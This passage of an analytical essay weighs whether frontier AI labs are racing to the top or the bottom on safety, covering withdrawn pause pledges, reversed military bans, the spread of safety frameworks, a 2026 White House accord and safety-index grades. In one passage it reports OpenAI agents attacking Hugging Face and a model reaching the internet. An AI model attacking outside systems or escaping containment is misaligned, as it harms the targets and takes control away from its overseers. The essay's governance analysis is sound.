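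Companies had promised little before 2023. In July 2023, seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. xAI, which Musk had just founded, was not among them.

### Pause commitments

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy two months later. It defined "AI Safety Levels", sets of protections matched to what a model can do. Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became too capable for its protections, according to the wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it still described a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

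Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ended that commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. Its remaining promises about rivals depend on the state of the race and mostly concern "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

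| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor at that level, or close to it, can make such an argument | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their risk reduction |
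| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival. The race model predicts the most danger in that situation, which is also the most likely one if CA23 is right about how short Anthropic's lead will be.

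The standard of evidence also makes it easier for Anthropic to carry on. Suppose it has four close rivals, all careful, and a 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each. If those chances are independent, it has only a 24% chance of getting strong evidence about all four, so it would usually be free to continue even though every rival was careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often have too little information to tell which situation it is in.

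An Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the company should not tie itself "to the mast". In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost relayed, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

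In the policy, Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add protections while the others carried on, the least protected developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This describes a race to the bottom, the opposite of the race to the top that Anthropic's chief executive argues for. But Anthropic also writes that the situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected to have to choose between pausing and keeping up, not because a pause had already harmed it.

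The new policy adds some duties. Anthropic commits to keeping its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as before, whatever its rivals do. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, its board and the company's trust must approve the report. These duties make it harder for Anthropic to take risks without explaining itself, but they do not require it to stop taking them.

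In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but that doing so openly is better than "silently breaking them later". Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute was still asking it to reverse the change.

Other companies have retreated too. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, agreed to publish plans for measuring the risks of their frontier models. According to a British minister quoted in ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, leading companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. Two years later, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities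 grow* (2026) reported that the Institute's reviewers found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

The reviewers said Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. They gave less detail about Meta. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework now has a clause that depends on what competitors do, but its safeguards still apply unless OpenAI finds a reason to relax them. Anthropic received a higher grade than OpenAI, but its promise is weaker on this point because it has to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals.

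OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change. A lower-rated company acted first and Anthropic followed, which fits a race to the bottom. But one reviewer thinks Anthropic's retreat "undermined safety frameworks across the board", which would mean Anthropic also influenced lower-rated companies. If rivals copy a careful company's good example, as Amodei hopes, they can also copy its retreat.

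The companies' behaviour has not worsened as clearly as their promises. Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models for about four months, starting in the month it dropped the pledge. OpenAI interrupted training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. A company can pause without having promised to, but without a promise, outsiders can't predict when it will pause or hold it accountable if it doesn't.

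### Military work

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models. According to the Future of Life Institute, they gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026 and began seeking defence partnerships, as xAI and Mistral were doing. xAI is committed to military work "without ideological constraints". Mistral disclaims responsibility for how its military customers deploy its models.

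Four companies with better grades have therefore moved towards two companies with an F, much as we would expect in a race to the bottom. They have not moved all the way, since Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance and lost its Pentagon business over them. The order of events also fits a race to the bottom badly, because the most careful company should be the last to lower its standards, but the Institute describes Anthropic as an early mover in national security work.

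Demand and pressure from the US government may explain the change better than rivalry does. The government had a lot of money to spend, wanted the models, and threatened Anthropic for setting conditions. It is also debatable whether military work is a decline in safety, since someone who thinks democracies need the best AI for their defence could call the old bans irresponsible. The reversal is good evidence that these companies will drop a restriction when a large customer objects to it, but we can infer little from it about how they handle biological weapons or loss of control.

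### Calls to slow down together

By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, within days of each other. Hassabis had already said at Davos that he would support a pause if every competitor joined. The Future of Life Institute points out that all these offers depend on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that everyone can verify. No company offered to go first, and none settled what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

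Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed the essay's call to slow down. Chen also reports a suspicion that the largest labs want to write rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Later that month, Altman said that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model".

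These statements do not fit a simple race to the bottom, in which nobody would want to talk about slowing down, but they are weak evidence of caution. A company with no intention of slowing down could make the same offer without giving anything up, and the condition about China makes it unlikely that anyone will have to act on the offer soon. On 29 September Trump said he had not wanted to cooperate much with China "because we're leading", although the two countries had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

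The offers would mean more if they specified what would trigger a stop and required fewer participants. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could each agree to stop at a particular capability if the other two did, without waiting for China, though American competition law might be an obstacle.

The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. OpenAI was still among the leaders in November despite its pauses, which is evidence against the strongest version of that claim but doesn't show that a company could stop alone for a year.

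### Practices that spread

The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for a race to the top. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in February 2025. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had a framework by June 2026. DeepSeek's December summary of its risk policy arguably counts as a sixth.

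No law required a framework when these five companies first published theirs, so the law can't have been the direct cause. Imitation is plausible, especially for OpenAI, which credits METR's proposal as an influence. But governments were also asking companies to publish. In late 2023 six leading companies published their plans for managing risk at the request of the United Kingdom, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* reported. The companies that signed the Seoul pledge agreed to publish by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published that month, so they were probably meeting the deadline more than following Anthropic.

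Not every company met the deadline, which carried no penalty. Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and Mistral also signed in Seoul but missed it by more than a year.

The law better explains the later versions. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all cover how developers manage severe risks, and the Institute says the five American-owned companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. California's legislators can easily regulate all five. The EU's rules had not been enough to make Mistral publish a framework.

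Imitation and law are hard to separate here because lawmakers were imitating the companies. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Amodei's theory predicts this. However, the practice that spread was publishing a framework. Anthropic, which started that practice, removed the central promise from its own framework about a year after all five American companies had frameworks.

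Safety cases spread more slowly. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that safety-case methods had inspired its new way of assessing models, and in 2026 it rebuilt its industry recommendations around a demand for a "strong argument" that risk is low. OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026. It also began to require a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. This was an improvement, because the Institute had urged OpenAI to check the risks of internal use earlier.

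OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic, but both could have taken the idea from aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI tightened its rules within months of its agents attacking Hugging Face, and after a second model had reached the internet. This timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to its own accidents, which could have made it more careful even without Anthropic's example.

Safeguards against misuse have improved too, at least among the leaders. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* reported in December 2024 that attackers could get past the safeguards of every flagship model. In May 2025 Anthropic first applied its third level of protections, to Claude Opus 4, after evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons (described in the post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*). Two months later, OpenAI first treated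 one of its models as High-risk for biology. By July 2026, FAR.AI had found no reliable way past the safeguards of either company's model using automated attacks.

FAR.AI and the Institute used different tests, so nobody can say exactly how much stronger the safeguards became. But the safeguards clearly got stronger while both companies loosened their promises. xAI did not keep up, despite having better examples to follow.

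### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #83* (2026). The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent outside auditor check whether the controls work, and have a committee of each board review the results. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

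xAI's signature may matter most. In June the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found that it lacked any advisory, audit or oversight body for its safety framework, and they considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding". If it now gets an internal safety team, an auditor and a board committee, its governance will have improved a great deal. Anthropic has less to change, because its February policy already promised a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. NPR noted that the companies were already doing some of what the accord asks, or had promised to.

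So practices associated with the better-rated companies are spreading to xAI, which has an F, as they should in a race to the top. But xAI agreed to them at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Without those failures and the pressure from Washington, xAI might not have agreed.

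In October, the task force that oversees the accord told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In December, it agreed with them that they would form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

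Results may be uneven. On average, companies had publicly shown that they were keeping only about half of their 2023 commitments to the White House. An independent board committee may have little power at SpaceX, where Musk controls most of the votes. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that the government should put "so much faith in self-policing".

Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. A company that signed might want stricter rules later or hope to avoid them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by December Congress had three serious bills to consider, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. When companies adopt auditing while such bills are pending, an outsider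 can't easily tell whether they are improving voluntarily, anticipating the law, or trying to prevent it.

### Grades over four editions

The Future of Life Institute has graded companies four times since December 2024, so its scores can show whether the best and worst companies have moved closer together. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is misleading, though, because the institute keeps adding companies. DeepSeek entered in July 2025 with the lowest score, and Mistral did the same in July 2026.

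Tracking only the six companies that appear in every edition is fairer. The table compares the average for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the average for Meta, xAI and Z.ai. The last column gives the number of companies, indicators and reviewers.

| Edition | Highest minus lowest, all companies | Average of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Average of Meta, xAI and Z.ai | Gap between the averages | Companies / indicators / reviewers |
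|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.48 | 1.67 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 6 / 42 / 7 |
| July 2025 | 2.27 | 2.17 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 7 / 34 / 6 |
| December 2025 | 1.69 | 2.35 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 8 / 35 / 8 |
| July 2026 | 2.33 | 2.32 | 0.95 | 1.37 | 9 / 37 / 7 |

The average score for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rose by 0.65 points over the whole period, while the average for Meta, xAI and Z.ai rose by 0.11. The gap between the two averages has widened in every edition, mainly because the first group improved. A race to the top or to the bottom should have narrowed the gap.

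About two thirds of the widening came between the December 2024 and July 2025 editions, when the Future of Life Institute also cut its indicators from 42 to 34 and changed some of the reviewers. That part could be largely due to these changes in method. Later editions are easier to compare, because the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) used 35 indicators and the Summer 2026 edition kept all of them and added only two.

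Between those two editions, seven of the eight companies that appear in both lost points. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each lost between 0.01 and 0.07, less than one strict reviewer could take off a company's score. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the boundary at 2.3. (The Institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text.) Alibaba lost 0.11, Z.ai 0.24, xAI 0.52 and DeepSeek 0.55.

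Only Meta improved its score, from 1.10 to 1.32, and it rose from sixth place to fourth. The change in rank overstates its progress, because xAI and Z.ai fell so far that Meta would have come fourth even with its old score. Meta's grades rose most for sharing information and for its safety framework, but fell from D+ to D- for current harms, the part of the index that covers what a company's products do.

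That fall may be partly due to the method, because both new indicators, which cover military work and a company's handling of serious incidents, are in the current harms part of the index. But they don't explain the widening gap. The gap between the same two groups still grows, from about 1.33 to 1.53, when only the published letter grades for the other five areas are averaged.

xAI's score may have fallen partly because the company did not answer the Institute's survey, which it had answered for every earlier edition of the index. Z.ai answered and still lost points, mostly on risk assessment and governance.

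Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the edition that covered its retreat from its promise to pause. The grade covers the whole framework, so it could rise despite the loss of the most important promise. The reviewers criticised the retreat sharply, but they also thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed and gave it credit for promising outside reviews.

### Which prediction fits best

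The pattern of withdrawn promises and stronger safeguards fits Anthropic and OpenAI well. It fits Google DeepMind less well, because the company weakened its promises and FAR.AI still found its safeguards poor in July 2026. The weakening of pause commitments and military bans looks like a race to the bottom, while the spread of published frameworks and outside audits looks like a race to the top.

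Commercial cost explains much of this pattern. Writing a framework or appointing a senior person to manage risk has little effect on a company's revenue, so others can copy it without falling behind. A company that promises to pause might lose its lead, and one that bans military use loses a very large customer. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its policy when it promises to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar or lower, but not necessarily to delay for it. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay of Mythos are exceptions because they were costly and largely voluntary, but they were short and responded to a particular danger.

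xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral fit neither race. The leaders have not sunk to their level, and they had not risen by June 2026. DeepSeek's new policy and xAI's signature on the accord came later, and neither has had time to change much.

The causes of these changes are harder to identify. The US government contributed to movement in both directions, first pushing Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use and later pushing six companies to hire auditors. Models also became far more dangerous. For a company whose models can find unknown security flaws by themselves, a C grade in 2026 may take much more work than a C in 2024 and may still leave the public less safe.

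Nobody can observe what the other companies would have done without Anthropic. METR had proposed safety frameworks independently, and another company might have adopted the idea first. Anthropic's claim that competition caused its retreat is also hard to check, because a company that simply wanted more freedom would probably say the same.
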